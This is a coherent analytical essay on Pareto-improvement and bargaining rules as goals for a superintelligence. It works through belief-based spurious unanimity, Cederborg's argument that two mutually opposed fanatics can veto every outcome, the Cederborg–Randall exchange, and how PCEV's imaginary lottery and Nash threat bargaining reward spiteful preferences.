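A rule against making anyone's result worse in any possible future would forbid some sensible precautions. Suppose the expected decline to 6 is an average of two possible futures, with a 60 per cent chance that Ann and Ben stay at 10 and a 40 per cent chance that they fall to 0. Option x guarantees Ann 9. This improves her prospects by 3 points, but the rule would forbid it because there is a 60 per cent chance that she would have been better off without it. The rule would also forbid fire insurance, which leaves people slightly poorer if their houses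 don't burn down. It would be hard to apply even after the event, because nobody can observe the future that Ann would have had without x.

A rule that judges changes by their effect on each person's prospects can allow serious harm to a few people. Suppose routine cancer screening does slightly more harm than good on average, because it causes false alarms and unnecessary treatment, and every woman in a group has the same chance of benefiting. Abolishing the screening would improve each woman's prospects, but a few women would die early from cancers that screening would have found. Those women already have the disease and would object if they knew.

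Under proposals that rely on extrapolated preferences, more knowledge can leave fewer changes that everyone accepts. If the women's extrapolated preferences take account of who has cancer, those who have it will refuse to give up the screening, and the apparent unanimity disappears.

A rule could also require everyone's prospects to improve and forbid any result that leaves someone below a fixed floor. With a floor of 8, Ann and Ben could toss their coin, because the loser would still have 9. Whoever chose the floor would have some of the same power as someone who chooses a baseline.

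### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

How people judge their prospects depends partly on what they believe. Suppose two rivals are considering a fight, and each thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A win is worth 10, a loss costs 20, and keeping the peace is worth 0. Each calculates his expected gain from fighting as 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both prefer to fight. By their own judgment, the fight is a Pareto improvement on peace. But one of them must lose, so their chances of winning can't add up to 180 per cent. Whoever wins, the two results add up to −10.

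*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a similar case in which two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values victory at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5, and each thinks he has at least an 85 per cent chance of winning. If they had similar beliefs, they wouldn't fight. The paper concludes only that their agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that society should forbid it.

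Mongin (2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour, which an international organisation will pay for if they agree. Some of them welcome the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear. The others value the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little more convenience without threatening it. Mongin argues that the organisation can't justify the project by pointing to this unanimous support. He doesn't claim that the bridge is a bad idea, and the organisation might find another reason to build it.

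Spurious unanimity doesn't require people to be foolish or overconfident. Suppose Ann wants c and Ben wants d. Ann thinks an event will probably happen, and Ben thinks it probably won't. Both will prefer a plan that produces c if the event happens and d if it doesn't to the reverse plan. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of rational choice, two people who assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will have infinitely many agreements of this kind. Two governments might support the same AI project because each expects to end up controlling it.

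Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a stricter test for changes whose results are uncertain. Everyone affected must prefer the change given their own beliefs, and there must also be at least one set of probabilities that would lead them all to prefer it if they all believed it. The fight fails the second condition. The first rival gains on average only if his chance of winning is above two-thirds, and the second gains only if that chance is below one-third, so no single probability satisfies both.

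The condition also rules out a bet on the price of oil. In the paper's example, two people have a dollar each. One thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and the other thinks the chance is one-third. They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with about $1.33 on average. But they have only two dollars between them, so no shared probability can lead both to expect more than a dollar. The equations would look the same if they traded fruit because one liked apples and the other liked bananas. Gilboa and colleagues treat that trade differently because a taste for apples can't be mistaken, whereas at least one of the beliefs about oil must be.

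Some agreements between people with different beliefs pass the test. In another of the paper's examples, a computer scientist needs $1 million to start a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded. She thinks the chance of success is 90 per cent but won't risk her own money. An investor thinks it is only 30 per cent, but he is willing to put up the money for half the profit. By his own estimate, he gains 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million, or $0.8 million on average. If he shared her estimate, his expected gain would be even larger, so both of them would want the deal under her belief.

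The second condition is practical because an outsider can apply it without knowing what people actually believe. A mediator who knew what each government stood to gain or lose from an AI treaty could look for one set of probabilities that made it worthwhile for all of them. But nobody has to believe those probabilities, and they don't have to be reasonable. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by pointing out that if each person may be mistaken, all of them may be. The test therefore detects bets between people who disagree, but not a mistake that everyone makes. For example, switching on a dangerous AI could pass the test if everyone wrongly thought it was safe.

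*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) considers a stricter condition, that everyone must prefer the change under each person's beliefs. Suppose a joint project benefits one country if the chance of success is above 50 per cent and another if it is above 20 per cent. The first country puts the chance at 60 per cent and the second at 40 per cent. Both want to go ahead, and both would gain if the first country's estimate were correct, so the project passes the no-betting test. It fails the stricter condition because the first country loses by the second country's estimate. The stricter condition protects the first country if it is too optimistic, but it also means that the second country's lower estimate can block a project that both want.

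Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2004 that society should have to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. They showed that society's beliefs must then be a weighted combination of individual beliefs, and its values a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the two rivals' beliefs count equally, society gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected result of −5, so it prefers peace. But this approach again requires adding one person's utility to another's.

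Agreement on probabilities can also be misleading if people know different things. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, since the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is even. Both people are wrong, and they would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the 2004 proposal, which can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know.

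Pooling information doesn't help when nobody has enough of it to assign a probability. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for such people, because it assumes each of them has definite odds in mind. Many people asked to approve a superintelligence would have no such odds.

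## The argument that one person can block every change

Even if everyone agreed about the baseline and the odds, a rule that allows only Pareto improvements might allow nothing. Thomas Cederborg studies what would happen if a powerful AI pursued exactly the goal people had chosen for it. In the LessWrong post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he examines Davidad's idea of letting delegates choose only among Pareto improvements. He claims that whatever a powerful AI did, even if it did nothing, it would make things worse for someone in a large group. The admissible set would therefore always be empty, and he concludes that the idea is "not a coherent proposal".

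The post makes this claim in a few sentences and offers no evidence about real people. Cederborg argued for it at greater length in exchanges with Davidad and, later, Martin Randall, a LessWrong reader whose replies appear in *All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies*.

### Two people who can reject everything

Every outcome either has a given feature X or lacks it. If one person thinks every outcome without X is worse than the baseline, and another thinks every outcome with X is worse than the baseline, then one of them objects to each possible outcome, so none is a Pareto improvement. This is true however many outcomes there are. A superintelligence might think of a trillion plans that no human would, but each would still lead to an outcome that either has X or lacks it.

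Someone who insists on X can block every change only if somebody else can't accept X. Cederborg thinks a population of billions is bound to contain such pairs of people. He suggests picturing the Pareto rule as many trillions of separate demands, because a significant share of people have non-negotiable views about how billions of others should fare.

Cederborg's example to Davidad involves two religious fanatics, Gregg and Jeff. Each thinks heretics must suffer, but their religions differ so much that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. If an AI cures a woman's cancer, whichever of them considers her a heretic counts the cure as a loss. The AI can't improve Gregg's life either, because Jeff considers him a heretic. An AI that hurt people instead would also fail the Pareto test, because its victims would object. The argument holds only if no offer could win over Gregg or Jeff,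 and Cederborg stipulates that even more influence over the far future wouldn't persuade them to tolerate an AI that spares heretics.

Choosing a worse baseline doesn't help with such people. Cederborg imagines one in which an AI makes everyone feel that they are on fire, for as long as it can. Relieving either Gregg or Jeff would be a loss to the other, so both would stay in that state along with everyone else, even though almost any change ought to count as an improvement. Cederborg's argument needs only two people this extreme, though he accepts that they must be rare.

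### Bob's objection to the AI itself

Another of Cederborg's characters, Bob, is less extreme. Bob considers a man called Dave a heretic and thinks that anything as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish him. He would consider an AI that failed in this duty unethical, and he would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave strongly objects to being punished. If the baseline is a world with no superintelligence, as Davidad proposes, every superintelligence is ruled out, because either Bob or Dave would prefer the baseline.

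| Outcome, compared with no superintelligence | Bob | Dave |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes everyone rich and punishes Dave | may accept | objects |
| The AI makes everyone rich and leaves Dave alone | objects | accepts |
| The AI does nothing | objects | may accept |

The AI's world is worse for Bob than the baseline because something with the power to punish Dave is in charge and doesn't do it. Dave's escape alone doesn't make it worse, since he goes unpunished in the baseline too.

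Cederborg builds Bob from common moral reactions. Most people would say a trained firefighter who comes across a burning house with people inside has a duty to act. They would think badly of a man who saw a serious crime, could have called the police at no risk, and didn't. Many people think the wicked deserve punishment, and many care who holds power as well as how they use it. Some people say heretics deserve to burn in hell, and Cederborg thinks at least a few of them mean it.

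No gift is large enough to change Bob's verdict, because he doesn't weigh the AI's good deeds against its bad ones. To Bob, an AI that spares Dave is unethical whatever else it does, just as a murderer who later saves lives is still a murderer. Cederborg says Bob could still believe that people can make up for almost any other wrong by paying enough money.

These reactions may be common separately, but Bob must have all of them at once and care about them more than about anything the AI could give him, and each condition makes such a person rarer. Cederborg concedes that some people who talk like Bob would back down in real danger, and that others would abandon their principles for a reward as small as a nice cake. He claims only that, out of billions of people, some would do neither.

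The same difficulty arises, in principle, with any economic policy. A tax reform that makes everyone richer also makes heretics richer, so it isn't strictly a Pareto improvement if even one taxpayer wants heretics to suffer. Cederborg points out that economists ignore that taxpayer. This does little harm in an ordinary political debate, because he has no veto and would probably oppose the reform on other grounds. But nobody could ignore him under a rule that gave every fanatic all the relevant facts and a real veto.

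Other readers have looked for ways to protect Dave without asking Bob to give anything up. A commenter on Cederborg's earlier post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests that people could have all knowledge of their existence deleted from other people's minds. Cederborg replies that the fanatics want every heretic punished, and would still consider the AI unethical if they couldn't name anyone it had spared. Randall suggests that someone who merely likes the sight of burning heretics could watch simulated ones. That might satisfy a person who wants an experience, but Bob's preference is about what the AI does, so deceiving him wouldn't make the outcome any better by his standards.

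### Twenty cakes

Randall first replied to Cederborg that spite reduces the available gains but doesn't eliminate them. He imagined nine heretics and one fanatic, each with one cake. One button makes a new cake each time someone presses it, up to twenty times, and another tortures people. A heretic gains a point for each cake he receives and loses a point for each unit of torture. The fanatic gains a point for each cake of his own and for each unit of torture a heretic suffers, and loses a point for each cake that goes to a heretic.

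Suppose the fanatic gets eleven new cakes and each heretic gets one, with no torture. Each heretic gains a point. The fanatic gains eleven points from his own cakes and loses nine because of the heretics' cakes, so he comes out two points ahead. Randall admits this isn't especially fair, but all ten people prefer it to the baseline. He thinks such deals exist whenever the gains from cooperating outweigh people's wish to harm each other. He expects this to hold in practice because real-world fanatics and heretics already trade.

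Neither Randall nor Cederborg works out what happens as the fanatic becomes more spiteful, but the algebra is short. Suppose he loses *w* points, instead of one, for each cake that goes to a heretic. If each heretic gets *h* cakes, the fanatic gets the remaining 20 − 9*h*, and he is no worse off as long as

20 − 9*h* − 9*wh* ≥ 0, which means *h* ≤ 20 / (9(1 + *w*)).

If people can cut the cakes into pieces of any size, the limits are as follows.

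| Points the fanatic loses per heretic's cake (*w*) | Most that each heretic can get | Fanatic's share at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.22 cakes | 0% |
| 1 | 1.11 cakes | 50% |
| 10 | 0.20 cakes | 91% |
| 100 | 0.02 cakes | 99% |

However large *w* is, the heretics can get some cake, and the amount each can get grows in proportion to the total. This fits Drexler's argument that abundance makes agreement easier, although growth doesn't reduce the fanatic's share. If he won't let the heretics have any cake no matter what he gets in return, they get none. The admissible set still isn't empty, because the fanatic could have all twenty cakes and the heretics in Randall's example wouldn't mind. Only a heretic who cared about what the fanatic gets would block that too.

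The result also depends on there being only one fanatic. If there are several, each needs compensation for every cake that goes to a heretic. With *m* equally spiteful fanatics who don't mind one another's cake, the heretics together can have at most 1/(1 + *mw*) of the total. With a thousand fanatics and a *w* of 1, that is about 0.1 per cent.

Abundance also helps much less if the fanatic's enjoyment of each extra cake declines faster than his resentment of each extra cake a heretic gets. Suppose he values his own cakes on the logarithmic scale from Drexler's example, gaining a point each time his stock grows tenfold, but still loses a full point for every cake a heretic gets. Increasing his stock from one cake to a million gives him six points, so he would accept at most six cakes for all the heretics together. The world's fanatics and heretics do trade, as Randall says, but this shows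 only that they accept small gains for each other at today's level of wealth, not that they would accept enormous ones.

Two people who resent each other can rule out every shared gain, even if each would accept some shared gains. Suppose Gregg subtracts *w*₁ times Jeff's gain from his own, and Jeff subtracts *w*₂ times Gregg's gain from his. A plan that gives Gregg *a* and Jeff *b* leaves neither worse off only if *a* ≥ *w*₁*b* and *b* ≥ *w*₂*a*. Together these require *a* ≥ *w*₁*w*₂*a*, which is impossible for any positive gain if the product of the weights exceeds 1. If the weights are 3 and 0.5, Gregg insists on gaining at least three times as much as Jeff, but Jeff won't accept Gregg gaining more than twice as much as him. Making both of them a million times richer wouldn't help, because they disagree about the ratio of their gains.

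With the same weights, Gregg and Jeff can agree to harm each other. If Gregg loses 2.5 and Jeff loses 1, Gregg values the result at −2.5 + 3 = 0.5, and Jeff values it at −1 + 1.25 = 0.25. Both prefer this to the baseline, so it is a Pareto improvement if nobody else objects. But one friend or relative who objects can block it, and in a large population somebody almost certainly would. Gregg and Jeff then could not both gain or both lose. Other people could still gain from plans that left both men as they were, unless Gregg or Jeff resented those gains too.

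### Whether reflection would change Bob

The cake example works because the fanatic would accept something in exchange for dropping his objection, but Bob wouldn't accept anything. Randall therefore questioned whether Bob's view would survive extrapolation, since the delegates in this version of Davidad's proposal represent people's extrapolated preferences. He noted that Bob already lives with an unpunished Dave and puts up with other trade that benefits heretics. If there were no heretics, Bob wouldn't object to an AI that punished nobody, so Randall thought his objection must be a means to some other end. Randall also suspected that Bob would tolerate an idle AI in return for the torture of some heretics, which would mean that he is willing to trade. And the idea of heresy might mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe.

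Randall also expected extrapolation to make people more alike. He thought he differed morally from other people largely because of his experiences, including what he had learned and how he had reflected on it. If everyone had all the facts and unlimited time to think, he thought, only differences in genes and in the order of learning would remain. A reader commenting on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* goes further and guesses that no human would be fanatical after extrapolation, because people who advocate eternal torture are confused. The same reader doubts that most people have a single set of extrapolated preferences.

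Cederborg replied that Bob objects because he doesn't want an unethical AI to decide the world's future, not as a means to some other end. Bob would see such an AI's rule as a victory for bad people in the struggle for power. Randall had restated Bob's view as a list of five principles, including one that no amount of good can make up for a single forbidden act. Cederborg rejected most of the list. A chain of principles might fail at some step under reflection, but he describes Bob as reacting directly to one particular outrage, with no intermediate steps that new facts could undermine. Even if Bob learned that his values conflicted with an objectively correct morality, he might only need a word other than "unethical" for an AI that conflicts with his values, and he would dislike its rule as much as before.

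Cederborg's description makes it plausible that someone could keep Bob's view after reflection, but doesn't show that anyone would. Whether extrapolation preserves such a view depends on how the designers define the procedure. Cederborg says any procedure that got Bob to accept the AI would have rewritten his entire moral outlook in ways he would find horrific. Randall agreed that Bob might be horrified by his own extrapolated beliefs, and said every version of CEV carries this risk. He also thought every version would fail if an absolute objection like Bob's survived extrapolation.

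At this stage Randall estimated a 20 per cent chance that people like Bob would leave no Pareto improvements, which he thought was enough to justify more research. He gave a 20 per cent chance that their beliefs wouldn't survive extrapolation, a 50 per cent chance that some Pareto improvements don't conflict with those beliefs, and an 80 per cent chance that a parliament of extrapolated minds would carry out some extremely clever solution. If these three hopes were independent, the chance of all of them failing would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8 per cent. His overall figure is higher, which would make sense if he expected them to fail together, but he warned that none of his numbers was stable or precise.

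Randall suggested two improvements that Bob might accept. The delegates could create an AI that was unable to punish Dave and therefore had no duty to. Or they could create many AIs of roughly human ability, each of which would improve the world without deciding its fate. Cederborg answered that Bob would condemn the AI that created them. Bob sees no difference between deliberately making a successor that can't punish Dave and not punishing him, and filling the world with human-level AIs is itself a way of deciding its fate.

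Cederborg pointed out that the AI would have no reason to look for a very clever way around Bob's objection before it had worked out the admissible set, because the Pareto test is part of its goal. The delegates then negotiate only over what is in that set, so if it is empty they have nothing to discuss. A parliament that could add options through some ingenious trick could help Dave, but the fanatics' delegates could use the same power to add his punishment, and he would lose the protection that the Pareto rule was supposed to give him.

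If each person independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping Bob's view after reflection, the chance that nobody among 8 billion people would keep it is about 0.03 per cent. At one in ten billion, it is still only about 45 per cent. Randall's hope can therefore fail even if people like Bob are very rare. The hope is much stronger if reflection changes everyone for the same reason, for example because there are moral truths that any well-informed mind accepts. In that case, the hope depends on whether such truths exist, and the size of the population makes no difference.

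### Measuring from an idle AI

Randall eventually accepted Cederborg's argument as it applies to Davidad's baseline. He had overlooked that Bob compares every outcome with a world that has no superintelligence. If people build the AI, Bob gets the future he dreads, whether the AI makes a million cakes, one cake or none. No proposal can pass, so the AI does nothing, which leaves even Bob unhappy.

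Cederborg's charge of incoherence therefore depends on when people apply the rule. If they apply it before building the AI, an empty set means that they should not build it and everyone stays at the baseline, so the rule is coherent, though it may be a bad one. If they build the AI first and make the rule its goal, the AI has no admissible action. Doing nothing doesn't restore the baseline, because Bob objects to the AI's existence.

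To avoid this, Randall proposed the baseline in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob could then no longer reject a plan just because the AI exists, and he would have to consider that its makers, or some other group, might try again. The AI could always choose to do nothing, since that is the baseline and so can't leave anyone worse off than the baseline. Randall argued that if building the AI was a moral error, that error is already in the past when the AI considers its options, and only the options' effects on the future should count.

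Cederborg accepted that Bob would regard even a future with an idle AI as the one he dreads. He then introduced Bob2, who agrees with Bob about everything except how to classify an AI that never acts. Bob2 doesn't consider such an AI a person, so in his view it can't be unethical or in charge of anything. For him the new baseline contains no unethical AI, but the AI becomes one as soon as it does anything while leaving Dave unpunished. Cederborg thinks Bob and Bob2 differ in their values, so learning more facts wouldn't make them agree, and he expects many people in a population of billions to agree with Bob2 about this.

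Randall was "much less convinced" by Bob2 than by Bob. He thought the new baseline was an improvement and that this problem was not solved but was no longer the biggest. Randall's point about the makers trying again also weakens Bob2's veto. If they would soon replace the idle AI with one that acts and spares Dave, Bob2 gets an unethical AI in the baseline too, and he no longer has this reason to reject the plan. Bob2's veto is secure only if he expects the world to remain without an active AI, or to end in a disaster he would mind less than an unethical AI.

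Randall agreed that the AI would face trillions of demands from people who see the world in very different ways. But he thought that "septillions of reachable stars" made the range of possible actions even larger, and he expected many Pareto improvements as long as the demands weren't pathological. Cederborg replied that no number of actions helps if one person demands X and another refuses it. Randall's argument works for people who would give up a spiteful demand in exchange for more stars, but no number of stars can satisfy both members of a pair like Bob and Dave.

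Randall eventually agreed that people who want the reverse of what others want, such as Gregg and Jeff, make it very likely that the set of Pareto improvements is empty. He suggested not counting such preferences. Cederborg welcomed this as a different and far more interesting proposal, and said his earlier points about Pareto improvements didn't apply to it. But he thought other objectors could still leave the set empty.

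### What would have to change

Nothing in the exchange refutes Cederborg's logic. If every person has a strict veto, every preference counts, and two people make demands that no option can satisfy together, then no option is admissible. Supporters of a Pareto rule must either show that no such pair exists or relax the rule.

The simplest way to relax the Pareto criterion is to tolerate a few losers, as both Davidad's and Drexler's wordings allow. If a rule tolerated one loser in a million, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people could lose without blocking anything. Bob could be among them, and so could Dave, because the rule doesn't distinguish a man upset that a heretic went free from a heretic in agony. If there were only a few thousand heretics, the rule would permit their torture as long as everyone else approved or didn't care.

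Leaving some people out of the count raises a similar problem. Cederborg considers a case where only two people count, a man who regards half of humanity as heretics and an altruist who wants people's lives to go as well as possible. The man won't agree to anything unless the heretics suffer, and the altruist will agree if lives improve enough on average. They can therefore agree on a plan that makes the heretics much worse off and everyone else much better off. The plan qualifies as a Pareto improvement because the heretics' preferences are left out.

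Ignoring hostile preferences would remove Gregg and Jeff's reason for objecting, but Cederborg gives an example of a deadlock without hostility. Intef and Ahmose both admire ancient Egypt. Somebody destroyed a Middle Kingdom temple, and New Kingdom builders used its stones for a temple of their own, which is now also in ruins. Intef thinks anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple has a duty to do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Either demand would be trivial to meet, and hardly anyone else would mind, but the same stones can't go into both temples.

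Cederborg then supposes that the AI ignores any demand about its own ethics and that its baseline is a future in which it never acts. In that future, someone else launches a badly designed AI, which kills everyone and destroys the stones. Intef and Ahmose both regard this as an accident, like an earthquake, and both prefer it to a world in which the stones survive but nobody uses them to rebuild the right temple. So the set is still empty, but the argument now depends on people who prefer the death of everyone on Earth to a failure to rebuild a temple correctly. Cederborg concedes that very few people would have this preference, and that he hasn't thought deeply about people like Intef and Ahmose.

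Whether two such people exist is a factual question, unlike the choice of whose objections to count. Cederborg shows that their demands make sense, but not that anyone would still hold to them after reflection, with everything at stake. Studies of spite and the records of bodies that require unanimity provide some evidence about how stubborn people are now. Someone who stops just short of absolute refusal leaves the admissible set intact, but can demand large concessions in return for consent.

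## How extreme preferences gain bargaining power

Suppose Bob, the man who wants heretics punished, would now accept something in exchange for dropping his objection. He can demand more by threatening to hurt Dave, refusing to let Dave gain anything, or pretending to mind Dave's gains more than he does. A different disagreement point can remove the threat but not the refusal, and the pretence works as long as nobody can check what Bob really wants.

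### A parliament that expects a lottery

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a parliament of delegates as a way for one person to decide how to act when she doesn't know which moral theory is right. PCEV uses the same procedure for disagreements between people. The delegates must act as though a lottery will settle their vote, although none takes place, so they treat each vote for a plan as slightly raising its chance of winning.

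The imaginary lottery is meant to protect minorities. If the most popular plan won, 51 per cent of people could do whatever they liked to the other 49 per cent. In a lottery, a group with 49 per cent of the votes has a 49 per cent chance of getting its plan, so the majority has a reason to offer it something in exchange for its votes. Arbital gives the example of a small group that strongly opposes hurting animals, which could use its influence on that one issue and decide it.

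Cederborg noticed that the same mechanism helps a small group that wants to do harm. In his post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, and that a tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics aren't bluffing, since they believe heretics deserve it.

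The delegates of people who want heretics punished will vote for the maximum punishment unless they can trade a small chance of it for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates dread the maximum punishment so much that they agree to this trade, and nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that that heretic will care about them as much as possible. It then subjects each mind to the worst treatment the heretic can comprehend, for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics' delegates accept even this, as long as the AI could devise something far worse.

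The heretics may not stick together, either. In another version, half of them are willing to convert. The fanatics agree to spare the converts, and the converts' delegates then vote to punish the rest because they have no other way to protect their own people.

Less cruel people also benefit. Cederborg describes a man who wants everyone else punished but will settle for a bonus that hurts nobody, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. The worse the punishment he wants, the larger the bonus he can get.

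### Yudkowsky's 1 per cent

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023, which puts it in numbers. Suppose 1 per cent of people are trolls who would create a hell for everyone but themselves if they won the draw, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Give heaven a score of 1, nothing at all a score of 0, and hell a score of −100. If the other 99 per cent would all choose heaven, their expected score from a random dictator is

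0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would rather let the trolls use all the resources as they please, provided the trolls harm nobody. Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason not to start a negotiation from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

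The result depends on what Yudkowsky calls "negative skew", which means that an opponent can do far more harm than a friend can do good with the same resources. It doesn't require hatred, since someone whose favourite use of the galaxies happened to be terrible for everyone else would have the same power.

If a fraction *p* of people are trolls, the draw is worse than nothing for everyone else once hell is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as heaven is good. The rarer the trolls are, the worse their hell has to be to reach this threshold.

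| Share of trolls | How many times as bad as heaven is good hell must be |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 5 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 billion |

The problem can therefore arise in small groups. One reader of Cederborg's post suggested a case with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. By the formula, the other four would prefer no cake to the draw if a spanking was more than four times as bad for them as cake was good.

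Yudkowsky's calculation gives the worst deal that the 99 per cent would accept, but they might do better, depending on what the trolls would refuse. Suppose the trolls value hell ten times as much as having all the resources without hurting anyone, and get nothing they want when someone else wins the draw. A 1 per cent chance of hell is then worth as much to them as 10 per cent of the resources, so they won't accept less than that. The others would give up everything, so the two sides could settle anywhere between 10 and 100 per cent. The trolls would refuse anything less than all the resources only if they valued hell at least 100 times as much. Cederborg's fanatics, who care about punishment above all, may value it that much, but someone with a mild taste for cruelty doesn't.

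### Objections to the thought experiment

One commenter calls Cederborg's case a type of Pascal's mugging, in which a threat or promise is so enormous that even a tiny chance of it dominates the calculation. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the lesser punishment might already be close to that limit, and the heretics would have no reason to accept the lesser punishment. Cederborg agrees that they would refuse in that case, but he expects that an AI using all its ingenuity to horrify one particular person would find something far worse than that person could comprehend. He also says that people don't normally use the term "Pascal's mugging" for chances as high as one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

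A limit on how bad an outcome can be reduces the threat but doesn't remove it. Suppose the worst possible outcome has a score of −1,000 and 1 per cent of people are fanatics. The draw is then worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 to the heretics, so they would accept a certain punishment of −9 but not one of −10. More generally, they never accept a punishment more than *p* times as bad as the worst outcome, where *p* is the fanatics' share of the population. If the fanatics are one in a hundred, the worst outcome has to be over a hundred times worse than the punishment the heretics accept. If they are one in a billion, it has to be over a billion times worse, which is much harder to believe when the accepted punishment is already as bad as a person can comprehend.

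The same commenter suggests that nobody should have to stay in an outcome without consenting to it, so that suicide would always be possible. For a heretic who cared only about herself, this would raise the worst outcome to about 0, and the threat would no longer work. Cederborg replies that the AI could still carry out the lesser punishment after the heretics had gone, because it falls on other minds they care about. To remove the threat, the right to leave would have to cover those minds too.

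In 2026 the commenter who guessed that no fanatics would remain after reflection also argued that true fanatics are rare, so their votes count for little. The commenter added that evolved creatures can suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, but that minds designed for happiness might not have this asymmetry. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, trolls would need to be half the population before the draw became worse than nothing. The commenter isn't very confident about this. The point about designed minds helps less than it seems, because the delegates represent people whose minds evolved, and a fanatic who won the draw would be unlikely to create minds that couldn't suffer much.

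Reflection can also bring out hostility. Cederborg describes two animal rights activists who both say that they oppose the suffering of any sentient being. The first means it, but the second mainly wants people to have the correct morality and assumes they would adopt it if they knew the facts about factory farming. When he learns that fully informed people would still choose to eat meat, he decides that they deserve punishment. Nobody could tell the two men apart in a political debate, but PCEV would give the second more power than a large number of activists like the first.

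Cederborg replied to the objection that such people are rare by saying that the mechanism works the same way in any population. Whoever is most determined to hurt others, and stays that way on reflection, gets the most extra influence. This is true of the procedure, but how much harm it does still depends on how many such people there are and how strongly they want to hurt others.

Another reader doubts that PCEV would ever reach a negotiation. A party that could get its way by force won't accept a deal that gives it less than force would, and PCEV's imaginary lottery doesn't reflect what armed states could take. Cederborg also thinks PCEV is politically impossible, but his reason is that it gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. He believes that pointing out this flaw has removed most of the danger from PCEV itself. He worries more that the flaw went unnoticed for years, because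 other proposals may have undiscovered flaws too.

### Threats people choose and threats they mean

When several deals would suit everyone, economists often predict or recommend the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It maximises the product of people's gains over the disagreement point. Davidad would also use this solution.

Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists. The result must be Pareto optimal, and it must treat people alike if they are in the same position. It must not change if options that the parties wouldn't have chosen are removed, or if someone measures utility on a different scale, for example by multiplying all their scores by ten. The last condition means that Nash's solution, like the Pareto test, never compares how much two people care.

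In this simple version, the disagreement point is fixed. Nash later let the players choose it. In the game, as *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes it, each player first chooses a threat and then, knowing both threats, states a demand. If some plan satisfies both demands, the players carry it out. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

Suppose Bob and Dave are dividing 100 units, each cares only about his own share, and neither gets anything if they disagree. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. Now suppose Bob threatens to do something if they disagree that would make Dave lose 20 and Bob lose 10. Agreeing would then leave them 130 units better off in total than disagreeing. Nash's solution splits that gain equally, 65 each, so Bob ends up with 55 and Dave with 45. A threat increases a person's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the person making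 it, and that person loses nothing as long as they reach an agreement.

Bob doesn't have to dislike Dave to do this. If the rules stopped people from choosing threats, he would go back to 50. But Yudkowsky's trolls would create hell even if nobody could offer them anything to stop, so a ban on tactical threats wouldn't affect them. To remove their bargaining power, the rules have to exclude what they want to do to other people from the disagreement point.

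### What a refusal is worth

Davidad's proposal limits the random dictator to Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. If Bob wins the draw and wants Dave punished, he can't make Dave worse off than Dave would be in that world, but he can still deny Dave any of the gains.

Suppose that superintelligence would give the two men 100 units to divide, and that both stay at 0 without it. Dave cares only about his own share. Bob gains a point for each unit he gets and loses *w* points for each unit Dave gets. If Dave gets *D* units and Bob gets the rest, Bob's score is 100 − *D* − *wD*, or 100 − (1 + *w*)*D*. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains,

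*D* × (100 − (1 + *w*)*D*),

which is largest when *D* = 100/(2(1 + *w*)).

| Points Bob loses per unit for Dave (*w*) | Most that Bob will let Dave have | Dave's units under Nash | Bob's units | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 50 |

Bob's resentment of Dave's share gets him more units, but the extra units only offset that resentment. His score is therefore 50 in every row, and only Dave ends up worse off.

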